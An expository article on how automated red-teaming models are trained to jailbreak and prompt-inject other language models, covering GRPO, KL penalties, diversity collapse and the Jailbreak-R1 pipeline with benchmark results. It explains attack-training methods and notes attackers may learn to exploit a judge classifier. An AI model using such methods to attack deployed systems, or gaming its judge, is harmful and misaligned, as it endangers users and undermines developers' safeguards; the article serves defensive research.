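# Staged training of automated red-teaming models

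## What red-teaming models are and how they are trained

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its faults before an adversary does. For large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, this means writing prompts that make the model do something its developers have tried to prevent, such as giving dangerous advice or leaking private data. People first did this work by hand, and many still do. Since 2022, researchers have also trained language models, called automated red-teaming models, to write prompts that make another model fail, so that developers can fix the failures.

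Many research groups train red-teaming models in stages. They first train the model to imitate known attacks, then to write varied ones, and only then reward it for attacks that work. The extra stages are meant to avoid problems with a simpler version of the training.

### Attacker, target and judge

The basic set-up consists of an attacker, a target and a judge. The attacker writes a prompt, usually in pursuit of a stated goal. The target, which is the model under test, replies, and the judge decides whether the attack worked. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, set out this loop. The paper's judge could be a classifier trained to recognize offensive text, or a few lines of code that check the reply for a social security number. The loop needs no access to the target's internal workings, because the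 attacker can learn from the judge's verdicts alone.

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, for example, the Microsoft researcher Tava (2026) ran a loop in which the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 goals per iteration. The target answered all 1,536 attacks, and the judge marked each one a success or a failure. Those marks were the only reward used to update the attacker's parameters before the next iteration.

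Some researchers call the attacker a "red LM" or an "investigator", and some call any target a "defender". "Defender" is more useful when reserved for a target that is trained to resist attacks while the attacker is also being trained.

The two main families of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user who wants forbidden content tries to get past the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A prompt injection tries to make the model follow instructions it shouldn't follow. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injections, where a user tries to override the instructions of the application's developer, from indirect ones, where the hostile text is in a web page, document or tool output that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker. In the indirect case, the user is often the victim. The software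 developer Simon Willison (2024) complained of repeatedly seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking.

The difference matters for training because it changes how an attack's success is judged. A general moderation classifier can recognize many kinds of unsafe reply, whatever the prompt was. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that no such general test exists for injections, because a reply that links to a website may be right for one user's request and a sign of hijacking for another's. They therefore generated a separate yes-or-no question for each attack goal and had a language model answer it.

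### Why developers automate the work

One reason to automate red teaming is that hand-written test cases are expensive, which Perez and colleagues argue limits both how many a developer can collect and how varied they are. Another is that developers make models more robust by training them on attacks, and this takes a great many attacks. Wallace and colleagues argue that collections of human attacks are too small for this, so a model soon overfits to the patterns in the collection and stays vulnerable to other attacks. A third reason is speed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated red teaming as a way to find and patch holes in a web-browsing agent before attackers use them.

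Trained red-teaming models can now outperform people on at least some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announces the system Wallace and colleagues built, reports that the system's injections succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios differed from those used in training. But not all of the gap comes from specialized training. In the same kind of test, the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to produce a single attack, and did better when it could test drafts on the target.

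### Imitation, and trial and error

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training changes those probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example texts and adjusts the model to make them more probable. A red-teaming model trained this way quickly learns to imitate known attacks, but it learns only from the examples, and the training doesn't test whether its own attacks work on its target.

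In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes its own attacks instead of learning from examples. A reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attacks more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, treats supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as versions of one update rule. Supervised fine-tuning makes every example more probable with the same weight of 1, while reinforcement learning makes the model's own outputs more or less probable with a weight that depends on their reward. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning can therefore discover attacks that no example contained, provided it sometimes succeeds by chance.

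Left to itself, reinforcement learning will drag a model anywhere the reward leads, including into garbled or endlessly repeated text. The usual restraint is a penalty for straying from a starting point. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, write the attacker's objective in the standard form:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y,z)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

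Here $x$ is the goal, $y$ the attack, $z$ the target's reply and $R$ the reward. The attacker in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the attacker from before this round of training. The first term is the attacker's average reward. The second, the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, measures how far the attacker's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, describes the result as a "KL budget" that the trainer decides how to use.

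A hypothetical example shows how β, the weight on the KL penalty, affects training. Suppose one attack always works and receives a reward of 1, and the reference model would write it once in a thousand tries. An attacker that writes only that attack has a KL divergence of ln 1000, or about 6.9, from the reference model. With β at 0.01, the penalty is 0.07, far less than the reward, so the attacker still benefits from collapsing onto that one attack. With β at 0.2, the penalty is 1.38, which exceeds the reward. A weak penalty therefore allows the attacker to rely on a single attack, while a strong one preserves variety but keeps the attacker close to where it began.

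### How GRPO turns verdicts into updates

The algorithm behind most recent attackers is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Older methods trained a second network, often as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect, so that the trainer could tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO does without it. For each goal the attacker writes a group of attacks, and each attack's score is compared with the rest of its group:

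$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

The advantage $A_i$ of attack $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the attack gets the same advantage. The update makes those tokens more probable in that context if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose two of eight attacks on one goal succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one attack had succeeded, its advantage would have been 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

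If all eight attempts had failed, or all eight had succeeded, every reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the attacker would learn nothing from the group. This matters a great deal against strong targets, because an attacker that succeeds once in a thousand tries will draw a group of eight failures more than 99% of the time. The formula also gives each of the two successes in the example an advantage of 1.73 whether they are different ideas or the same sentence twice.

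As another safeguard, GRPO removes the incentive to change a token's probability too far in a single update. In Tava's settings, the objective gives no further benefit once the probability has risen by 20% for a token with a positive advantage, or fallen by 20% for a token with a negative one.

### Measuring success and variety

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed. ASR@k is the share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it can be much higher than ASR. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker whose injections worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra 18.3% of the time (ASR@1), while at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 45.0% of cases (ASR@10). If every case had been equally easy and every attempt independent, ASR@10 would have been about 87%. The successes must therefore have been concentrated in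 cases where the attacker succeeded repeatedly, while it failed in all ten attempts on more than half of the cases.

Researchers use "ASR" for different measures, and success rates are comparable only if they count the same thing. In an experiment on how attackers use repeated queries, Wallace and colleagues use "ASR" for the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeds, which elsewhere would be called ASR@k. OpenAI's announcement of the same system has a chart where ASR is an average over attempts.

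Success rates say nothing about variety, so researchers report a diversity score as well. One common kind looks at wording. BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that two texts share. Self-BLEU applies it within a single set of attacks, comparing each with the others, so a high Self-BLEU means a repetitive set. The other kind looks at meaning. An embedding model turns each attack into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions, and the score is the average distance between pairs:

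$$d(a,b)=1-\cos\big(\phi(a),\phi(b)\big)$$

where $\phi(a)$ is the embedding of attack $a$. A higher average means a more varied set. "How do I get into the building?" and "What's the way inside the office?" share hardly any word sequences and would look different to Self-BLEU, while an embedding model would put them close together. Tava divides the average distance after training by the average before it, so that 0.75 means the attacker has lost a quarter of its original spread.

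Developers want attacks with high coverage, meaning that they reach a large share of the target's actual weaknesses. Coverage can't be measured directly because nobody has a full list of those weaknesses, so diversity is used as an imperfect proxy.

### The 2022 experiment

Perez and colleagues compared four ways of making an attacker, and their results raised the problem that later work has tried to solve. The attacker was Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and the target was a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned to detect offensive language, served as the judge.

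The researchers began with zero-shot generation, which involves no training. They prompted the model for questions one might ask somebody and collected half a million, of which 18,444 drew an offensive reply. For the few-shot attacker, they put five of the earlier questions in the prompt as examples, favoring those that had drawn offensive replies. For the supervised attacker, they fine-tuned the model on the questions that had drawn offensive replies, using a single pass to preserve variety. The reinforcement-learned attacker started from the supervised one and received more reward when the judge rated the reply as more likely to be offensive. They trained it at three strengths of KL penalty. For comparison, they also included questions written by paid human adversaries.

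| Source of questions | Offensive replies (%) | Self-BLEU (higher = more repetitive) | Distinct three-word sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7 | 42.3 | 70.5 |
| Few-shot | 7.7 | 44.3 | 66.8 |
| Supervised | 8.7 | 49.8 | 61.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.40 | 13.9 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.35 | 27.7 | 79.3 | 33.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.30 | 42.3 | 84.4 | 23.3 |
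| Human adversaries | 11.7 | 48.5 | 69.1 |

Success rises and variety falls with each row down the six automated rows. At the weakest penalty, the attacker got an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but it mostly repeated one successful theme, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

Variety did not decline evenly, however. Going from zero-shot prompting to reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty nearly quadrupled the success rate but raised Self-BLEU by less than ten points, which left the attacker roughly level with the human adversaries on that measure. Variety collapsed when the penalty was then reduced slightly, from 0.40 to 0.35. Large gains in success therefore came with a loss of variety in this set-up, but the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning must cause one. The supervised attacker, trained by imitation, did barely better than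 the few-shot one, and its output was more repetitive.

Beutel and colleagues later found the same trade-off when they attacked GPT-4 Turbo, a much better defended model. An attacker rewarded only for success, apart from a penalty on length, succeeded 96% of the time with an average embedding distance of 0.02. An attacker that only followed a prompt succeeded 1% of the time with an average distance of 0.24.

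Staged training of attackers can be traced to Perez and colleagues, who built their strongest attacker in steps. They sampled questions from an untrained attacker, kept those that worked, trained a model to imitate them, and then improved that model with reinforcement learning. They didn't present this order as a discovery, and it resembles the usual training of chat assistants, which learn to imitate good answers before reinforcement learning begins. They also didn't test an attacker trained with reinforcement learning alone, so their results don't show how much the imitation step contributed. Later work, such as *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), built on their reinforcement-learned attacker.

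### Stages, mixed rewards and curricula

Descriptions of newer attackers often run together three ideas that are worth keeping apart.

Stages are successive periods of training, each with its own data, reward or target, and each starting from the model the previous one produced. Jailbreak-R1, for example, moves from imitation to exploration to attack.

A mixed reward combines several criteria at once, so an attacker can train on it from start to finish without stages. Beutel and colleagues scored each attack on its success, its resemblance to an example of the intended goal, its difference from earlier attempts and its length, then multiplied the scores that applied. Because the scores are multiplied, an attack with a near-zero score on one criterion can't make up for it with high scores on the others.

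A curriculum orders training by difficulty. Yin and colleagues trained one attacker against a sequence of increasingly robust targets. Each new target began a new stage, but the learning algorithm, training tasks and reward rule stayed the same, so the stages differed only in how hard the target was to break.

One system can combine all of these. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) first trains the attacker to succeed with a single message, then trains the resulting model on longer conversations, combining several rewards throughout. This makes it hard to tell which component is responsible for a result. If an experimenter removes an exploration stage and the attacks become repetitive, the cause may be the missing stage or the missing diversity reward that came with it. Only a comparison that keeps the reward and changes the order of the stages can separate the two.

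The phrase "cold start" also needs care because it has two nearly opposite meanings. Yin and colleagues use it for the problem that arises when every early attack fails, so all rewards are zero and the attacker has nothing to learn from. Guo and colleagues use it for a remedy, the supervised first stage that gives the attacker some knowledge of attacks before reinforcement learning begins. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the phrase in a similar way, for the supervised data that prepared its reasoning model R1. "No-reward start" is a clearer name for the problem and "supervised warm-up" for the remedy, although Jailbreak-R1 uses "warm-up" for its second stage, which rewards exploration.

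## Why rewarding success alone is not enough

The simplest way to train an attacker is by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when an attack works and 0 when it fails. Staged training is meant to address two likely problems with this method. Against a robust target, the attacker's early attempts all fail, so it has nothing to learn from. Once some attempts succeed, the reward makes the attacker repeat them until it uses only a few kinds of attack. The attacker therefore needs some training before the success reward is used, or something added to that reward.

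Each premise holds only under some conditions. The conclusion is also weaker than it may look, because adding to the reward doesn't require separate training stages.

### When every attack fails

GRPO learns by comparing attacks on the same goal, so it needs groups with mixed results. Yin and colleagues call a group informative if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. Suppose each attack on a goal succeeds independently with probability $s$, and the attacker writes $K$ attacks. All of them fail with probability $(1-s)^K$, and all of them succeed with probability $s^K$. Subtracting both from 1 gives the probability that the group is informative:

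$$\Lambda_K = 1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

For groups of 16, the size Tava used, the formula gives:

| Chance that one attack succeeds | Chance that a group of 16 is informative | Expected informative groups out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 0.99997 | 96 |

An attacker can start learning even when it rarely succeeds. At a 5% success rate, more than half of its groups are already informative. The formula is symmetric, so an attacker with a 95% success rate has the same proportion of informative groups.

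Larger groups are more likely to be informative, but the size needed becomes very large when successes are rare. *ThinkPrior* (2026), a paper on choosing training problems for reasoning models, gives 0.337 as the chance that a group of eight is informative at a 5% success rate. Doubling the group to 16 raises that chance to about 0.56. At a success rate of one in a thousand, however, a 50% chance of an informative group requires 693 attacks per goal. With 96 goals, that is about 66,500 attacks for one update, and each needs a reply from the target and a verdict from the judge.

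Informative groups also differ in how strongly they update the attacker. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with $k$ successes in a group of $K$, the GRPO update equals the difference between the average direction of the successes and that of the failures, multiplied by $\sqrt{k(K-k)}/K$. In a group of 16, the multiplier is 0.24 for one success and 0.50 for eight. A lone success has a higher advantage than each of eight successes would, but the group as a whole updates the attacker about half as strongly.

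Real goals vary in difficulty, so fewer groups are informative than the average success rate would suggest. Tava (2026) recorded both the success rate and the share of informative groups in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. Early in training, when 4.2% of attacks succeeded, the formula predicts that half the groups would be informative, but 39% were. Late in training, when 40.1% succeeded, it predicts nearly all of them, but 89% were. This gap would be expected if the target blocks every attack on some goals and none on others.

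Those figures also show that the first premise isn't true of every target. Tava's attacker had no supervised warm-up and targeted Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but every one of its 72 updates had enough signal to go ahead.

The premise does hold against the strongest models. Yin and colleagues tested an attacker that had trained only against a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, on GPT-5.6-Terra. It made ten attempts at each of 180 tasks, and all 1,800 failed. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 0.17%, and even at that rate fewer than 3% of groups of 16 attempts would be informative. Training it against GPT-5.6-Terra anyway produced an attacker with an ASR@10 of 1.6%.

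### Rare successes and no successes

A success rate near zero needs a different remedy from a success rate of zero. The clearest evidence comes from an earlier paper by the same research group, *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026). *PISmith* trained attackers against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model designed to resist prompt injection. Standard GRPO produced an attacker that succeeded in 5% of single attempts, averaged over 13 benchmarks.

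According to the researchers, when only a few attacks succeed, GRPO reinforces the particular wording of those few. As its output becomes less random, the attacker tries fewer new things and is less likely to find another success. It stops exploring before it has found anything that works broadly.

One approach kept the success-or-failure reward but changed how the algorithm learned from it. It added a bonus for randomness when the attacker's output became too predictable, and made the bonus larger when successes were scarce. It also multiplied the advantage of successful attacks when they were rare. The bonus alone raised the success rate to 57%, and the multiplier alone raised it to only 9%. Together they raised it to 87%, with no extra stage of training.

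The same algorithm scored 0% when Yin and colleagues used it directly against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. When no attempt in a group succeeds, there is no positive advantage to multiply. The randomness bonus can still change the attacker, but it doesn't indicate which changes are improvements.

That first success can come from imitating known attacks, training on an easier target, or using a graded reward. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a reasoning model that began with a 0% success rate on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, reached 79% against GPT-4.1 after a single stage of training on several partial scores. This shows that an attacker that starts with no reward can learn to succeed without an earlier training stage. It is weaker evidence about robust targets, because much of the initial failure came from the attacker, which often recognized that the task was adversarial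 and held back.

### How success narrows an attacker

The second premise is about what happens once attacks begin to work. Perez and colleagues had already found in their 2022 experiment that high success came with repetitive attacks. Tava's first study tracked what happened after each update, while the target was also learning.

The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Phi-4-mini was now a defender. Each of the 12 rounds had two attacker updates, then one defender update that trained Phi-4-mini to refuse attacks that had just worked. The attacker was rewarded only for success. After each of its updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals kept out of training, and Tava measured how much of the untrained attacker's diversity these attacks retained.

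By the end, three runs had kept 61% to 63% of their original diversity. The share of goals on which the first attack worked had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%, and near-duplicates had risen from at most 4.5% of pairs to between 13% and 21%.

Diversity did not decline steadily. In two of the three runs it first rose, to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, and no run met Tava's criterion for a clear reduction until the last check. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing low readings, which makes the statistical intervals look better than they should. The close agreement between the three final figures is still hard to explain by chance, although all three runs used the same 26 test goals.

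Diversity fell partly because attacks shifted towards one family, hypothetical framing, which grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% late in training. Yet in the third run, hypothetical framing made up only 32% of successes at the last update, and diversity fell as much as in the other runs. Attacks within each family also became more alike.

### Where the narrowing begins

In a second study, Tava looked for the cause by running the loop in three ways from the same starting models. The first run repeated the co-training, the second froze the defender so that the attacker trained against a fixed target, and the third kept co-training but halved the attacker's learning rate.

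| Arm | Diversity retained, iteration 12 | Diversity retained, iteration 24 | Attacks that succeed, iteration 12 | Attacks that succeed, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

Tava used these arms, together with records from the three earlier runs, to test six possible mechanisms.

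The attacker narrowed even when the defender was frozen, so defender adaptation is not a necessary cause of narrowing. A defender that learns to block attacks leaves fewer that work, which could limit the attacker's range, but the frozen arm narrowed before the co-trained arm and ended at about the same level. Defender updates seem to have delayed narrowing by about six iterations. Each update was small, at around 12 optimization steps, so a defender that trains harder might have a different effect.

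The row cap, another possible cause, did not skew the selection toward one kind of attack. Each attacker update used at most 512 of the roughly 1,200 to 1,500 attacks that carried a signal, and the selected attacks were as diverse as the full set, to within 2%.

A third possible explanation was that a few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow region that it then can't leave. The arm with half the learning rate had only small updates for most of its run and still lost 30% of its diversity. Large early updates may have made the other arms narrow sooner, because the arm with the largest ones also narrowed first.

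Length explains part of the measured decline in diversity, because attacks grew longer during training and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. After adjusting for length, Tava found smaller losses at iteration 24, with retained diversity of 0.68, 0.57 and 0.84 in the three arms. A measure based on wording showed no comparable decline.

Two compatible mechanisms remained. One is a success edge, meaning that some kinds of attack work better than others regardless of training. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous iteration. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. This advantage was about the same in all three arms and didn't shrink noticeably after a defender update.

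The other is reward reinforcement, in which training makes successful attacks more probable, so the next iteration inherits their lack of variety. This requires successful attacks to be less varied than the whole pool, and they were. In the three arms, the average distance between successful attacks was 0.70 to 0.93 of the distance between all valid attacks on the same goals. Successful attacks were also less varied than the whole pool in all 72 updates of the earlier runs. The gap was present at the first iteration, before training could have created it.

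### How one opening took over

By the end of training, most attacks began with the same four words. In the co-trained arm, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks during iterations 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% during the last four iterations. The frozen arm ended in the same range, and the arm with half the learning rate reached 62% to 77%.

Late in the co-trained arm, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time, and the rest still succeeded 52% of the time. This small difference could have a large effect because GRPO calculates an attack's advantage by subtracting the average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If the two kinds of attack are equally common, the average reward is 0.57, so attacks with the common opening have an average advantage of about +0.10 and the others −0.10. Training therefore makes the others less probable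 even though they succeed more often than not. Once attacks with the common opening make up 85% of the total, the average reward is close to their own success rate, so their advantage falls to +0.03 and that of the others falls to −0.17.

Tava recorded a similar pattern. As the common opening spread in the co-trained arm, attacks that used it had a positive average advantage. Later their average advantage was near zero, and attacks without it averaged between −0.12 and −0.18. This is a bad result for a developer who wants coverage, because the attacker gains ten percentage points of reliability but stops producing attacks that succeed about half the time.

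Success and diversity didn't conflict early in training, however. At iteration 8, the co-trained attacker could already succeed on 92% of the test goals within eight attempts, and its diversity was slightly above its starting value. Stopping there would have preserved both, but with a lower success rate per attempt.

### How far the evidence goes

The second study ran each arm only once. The co-trained and frozen arms had identical settings for the first two iterations, but their retained diversity differed by 0.16 by the second iteration. Differences of that size between arms may therefore be noise. The gap at iteration 12 is much larger, at 0.395. Tava planned the comparison at iteration 12 in advance but added the extension to iteration 24 after seeing the earlier results.

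A single classifier judged every attack, and no human checked its judgments. The higher success rate could therefore reflect the classifier's biases, in which case the attacker was partly learning to exploit them.

The more serious gap is that no experimental arm changed the reward. The case that the reward causes narrowing rests on ruling out alternatives and on correlations, some of them weak. If reinforcement drives narrowing, attack families that are over-represented among the successes should grow in the next iteration. In the three earlier runs, the correlation between over-representation and growth was 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. Tava therefore describes this explanation as consistent with the records and leaves the causal link untested.

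The penalty for straying from the reference model also had a very low weight, 0.005, and the 2022 experiment showed how much that setting can matter. But a stronger penalty may not be enough, since the attackers in *Learning to Attack and Defend* trained with a weight of 0.1 and still settled on a narrow set of framings. *Learning to Attack and Defend* also tested a bonus for randomness like the one in *PISmith*. With the bonus, the success rate fell by ten points. Average embedding distance rose from 0.30 to 0.34, but when the researchers read the attacks, they found mostly new surface detail on the same idea.

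*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of measurement to study two attackers trained with reinforcement learning, PISmith and the older RL-Hammer. Both include terms meant to keep attacks varied. A language model described how each successful injection worked, and the researchers reduced the descriptions to a list of recurring strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a set of attacks from another source. The score should rise if an attacker keeps finding new strategies. RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.20 against one model and 0.35 against another, while PISmith's stalled or fell after early training.

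The repetition made the attacks less useful for hardening a model. Against one of the models, PISmith broke 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer only 33%. He and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to harden that model on each set of attacks. The version trained on PISmith's attacks was broken by 47.5% of the strongest new attacks, compared with 27.5% for the version trained on RL-Hammer's. The test had only 40 cases, so the difference is eight cases, but PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defense in three of four comparisons.

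### Separate stages or a better reward

He and colleagues also made the kind of change that Tava's study lacked, giving successful attacks an extra reward when the strategies found so far explained them poorly. The score rose to about 0.60 and 0.77 against the two models, without a separate exploration phase. This score resembles the quantity they rewarded, which favors their method, but the attacks used for scoring came from elsewhere.

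A better reward doesn't always solve the problem. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding a diversity term to the reward in one configuration made attacks more varied and more successful on unfamiliar tasks, though slightly less successful on familiar ones. Adding the same term to the configuration that had worked best without it made training collapse, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

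An exploration stage can produce a more varied attacker for the next stage, but it ends before narrowing starts. If the next stage rewards only success, the same pressure to narrow returns. The benefit could last longer if the varied attacker also becomes the reference model, because the KL penalty would then keep later training close to it. *Learning to Attack and Defend* trained its attackers in stages and still reported narrowing, though none of those stages rewarded variety.

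The argument for stages is stronger when no attack succeeds. The extra reward in *PIPETTE* applies only to successful attacks, so the attacker can't earn it with varied nonsense. But a group of failures still earns nothing, so this reward can't get training started against a target that blocks every attack.

If failed attacks could also earn a reward for variety, the attacker would have a training signal from the first update. When every attack in a group fails, the success scores are equal, so only differences in variety determine the advantages. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales up even small differences to the usual size. Training would then begin with something like an exploration phase, even if no one had scheduled one. But the attacker could keep earning reward for varied failures long after it had learned to succeed. A separate stage limits that reward to the period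 when it is useful, but someone has to decide when that period ends.

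## A three-stage pipeline from start to finish

Jailbreak-R1, which Guo and colleagues published in June 2025, trains an attacker in three stages: imitation, exploration and attack. The attacker starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Guo and colleagues also trained Jailbreak-R1-Zero, which skips the imitation stage. The names follow DeepSeek's reasoning models R1 and R1-Zero, which differ in a similar way.

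### Learning from examples

The imitation stage uses about 2,000 examples, which Guo and colleagues filtered for variety and for keeping to their goals. Each example contains a goal, some written reasoning about how to pursue it, and an attack. The attacker earns no reward at this point. Training minimizes the usual supervised loss:

$$L_{\text{imitate}}=-\sum_{(x,\,t,\,y)}\log \pi_\theta(t,y\mid x)$$

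Here $x$ is the goal, $t$ the reasoning and $y$ the attack. The loss falls as the attacker assigns the examples a higher probability.

Because the reasoning comes before the attack, the attacker learns to choose an approach before it writes the prompt. In the later stages, when an attack does well, GRPO reinforces the plan along with the wording. An attacker that chooses among plans might explore more widely than one that only varies its phrasing. The paper's ablations, which each remove one part of the method, don't include a version without the reasoning, so they don't show whether it helps.

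### Rewarding variety before success

In the exploration stage, the attacker writes six attacks for each goal. The reward depends only on the attacks themselves, so the attacker can earn reward from the start, even if the target would refuse every attack.

A classifier marks each attack as on goal or off goal. It tolerates changes of wording and background detail, but the attack must still ask for what the goal asks for. The diversity reward then ranks the attacks by how much they differ from the rest of the group. A simple reward that combines the two is:

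$$R_{\text{explore}}(y_i)=c_i\cdot\frac{\operatorname{rank}(d_i)}{n}$$

The term $c_i$ is 1 if attack $i$ is on goal and 0 if it isn't, and $d_i$ is its average distance from the other attacks. The ranking covers only the $n$ on-goal attacks, and the least unusual has rank 1.

Suppose that attacks A to E are on goal and F has lost it. With invented distances, the group might look like this:

| Attack | On goal | Average distance from the others | Rank | Reward | Advantage |
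|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.22 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.88 |
| B | Yes | 0.25 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.29 |
| C | Yes | 0.31 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.29 |
| D | Yes | 0.36 | 4 | 0.8 | +0.88 |
| E | Yes | 0.44 | 5 | 1.0 | +1.46 |
| F | No | 0.71 | none | 0 | −1.46 |

F differs most from the other attacks in the group because it is about something other than the goal. If only diversity were scored, F would rank first, with an advantage of +1.46. The on-goal condition makes that advantage negative, so training makes F less probable. If the two scores were added instead of multiplied, F would still receive its diversity reward.

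With ranking, the trainer doesn't have to decide how much better a distance of 0.44 is than one of 0.36, and a single extreme value can't dominate the group. But ranking ignores the size of the differences. If A to E were near copies of one another, with distances between 0.010 and 0.014, they would still earn the same rewards. The total reward also depends only on how many attacks are on goal. It is 3 when five are and 3.5 when all six are. A rising average reward can therefore show that the attacker is staying on goal more often, but not that its attacks are becoming more varied.

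### Three weakened targets

The reward in the attack stage combines success with diversity. In its simplest form it looks like this:

$$R_{\text{attack}}(x,y,z_k)=J(x,z_k)+\lambda\,D(y),\qquad k=1,2,3$$

$J$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $D$ is a diversity reward between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The reply $z_k$ comes from version $k$ of the target.

If $\lambda$ is less than 1, any successful attack gets a higher reward than any failed one, and diversity affects only the ranking of attacks with the same result. When all six attacks succeed, diversity alone determines the advantages, so training still favors the attacker's more unusual attacks.

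Guo and colleagues made the three versions of the target by partly undoing the safety training in copies of the model. The attacker trains against the weakest copy first and the least weakened one last. If an attacker succeeded 1% of the time against the original model and 30% of the time against a weakened copy, about 6% of groups of six attempts would contain both successes and failures against the original, compared with 88% against the copy. Yin and colleagues pursued the same idea with a sequence of different models instead of weakened copies of a single model.

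If weakening makes the target comply with almost any request, a plain request earns as much reward as a skillful attack, and the attacker learns little about getting past refusals. The method also depends on attacks transferring from the weakened copies to the original. Outside researchers can't alter the weights of a commercial model that they reach only through its developer's interface, so their attacks have to transfer to it from weakened copies of a different model.

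The penalty for straying from the reference model had a weight of 0.01 in the exploration stage and 0.04 in the attack stage, so the attacker could stray further while exploring. By the arithmetic in the earlier KL penalty example, even the higher weight is too low to prevent collapse by itself, so any protection against narrowing in this stage had to come mainly from the diversity reward.

### Results on HarmBench

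*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard set of harmful requests for comparing attack methods. Guo and colleagues used these requests to test both versions of their attacker on eight models released between 2023 and 2025. The targets included small open models, such as Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, and commercial ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

They also ran six existing methods. PAIR and TAP use an ordinary language model that revises its attack after each reply. AutoDAN evolves attacks with a genetic algorithm, and AutoDAN-Turbo collects strategies as it runs. ArrAttack trains a model to write attacks that survive defenses, and GPO trains an attacker and a defender against each other.

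| Method | Average ASR (%) | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 22.18 | 2.23 |
| PAIR | 42.14 | 2.34 |
| GPO | 43.55 | 2.27 |
| TAP | 45.63 | 2.42 |
| ArrAttack | 46.00 | 3.46 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 52.31 | 2.60 |
| Jailbreak-R1-Zero | 55.87 | 1.72 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 65.19 | 2.05 |

Jailbreak-R1-Zero, which was trained without example attacks, beat all six existing methods, so imitation wasn't necessary for a competitive attacker. Adding imitation raised the average success rate by 9.3 points. Guo and colleagues describe the version without imitation as only marginally less successful and emphasize its lower diversity more. But the 9.3-point gap is more than twice Jailbreak-R1-Zero's lead over AutoDAN-Turbo.

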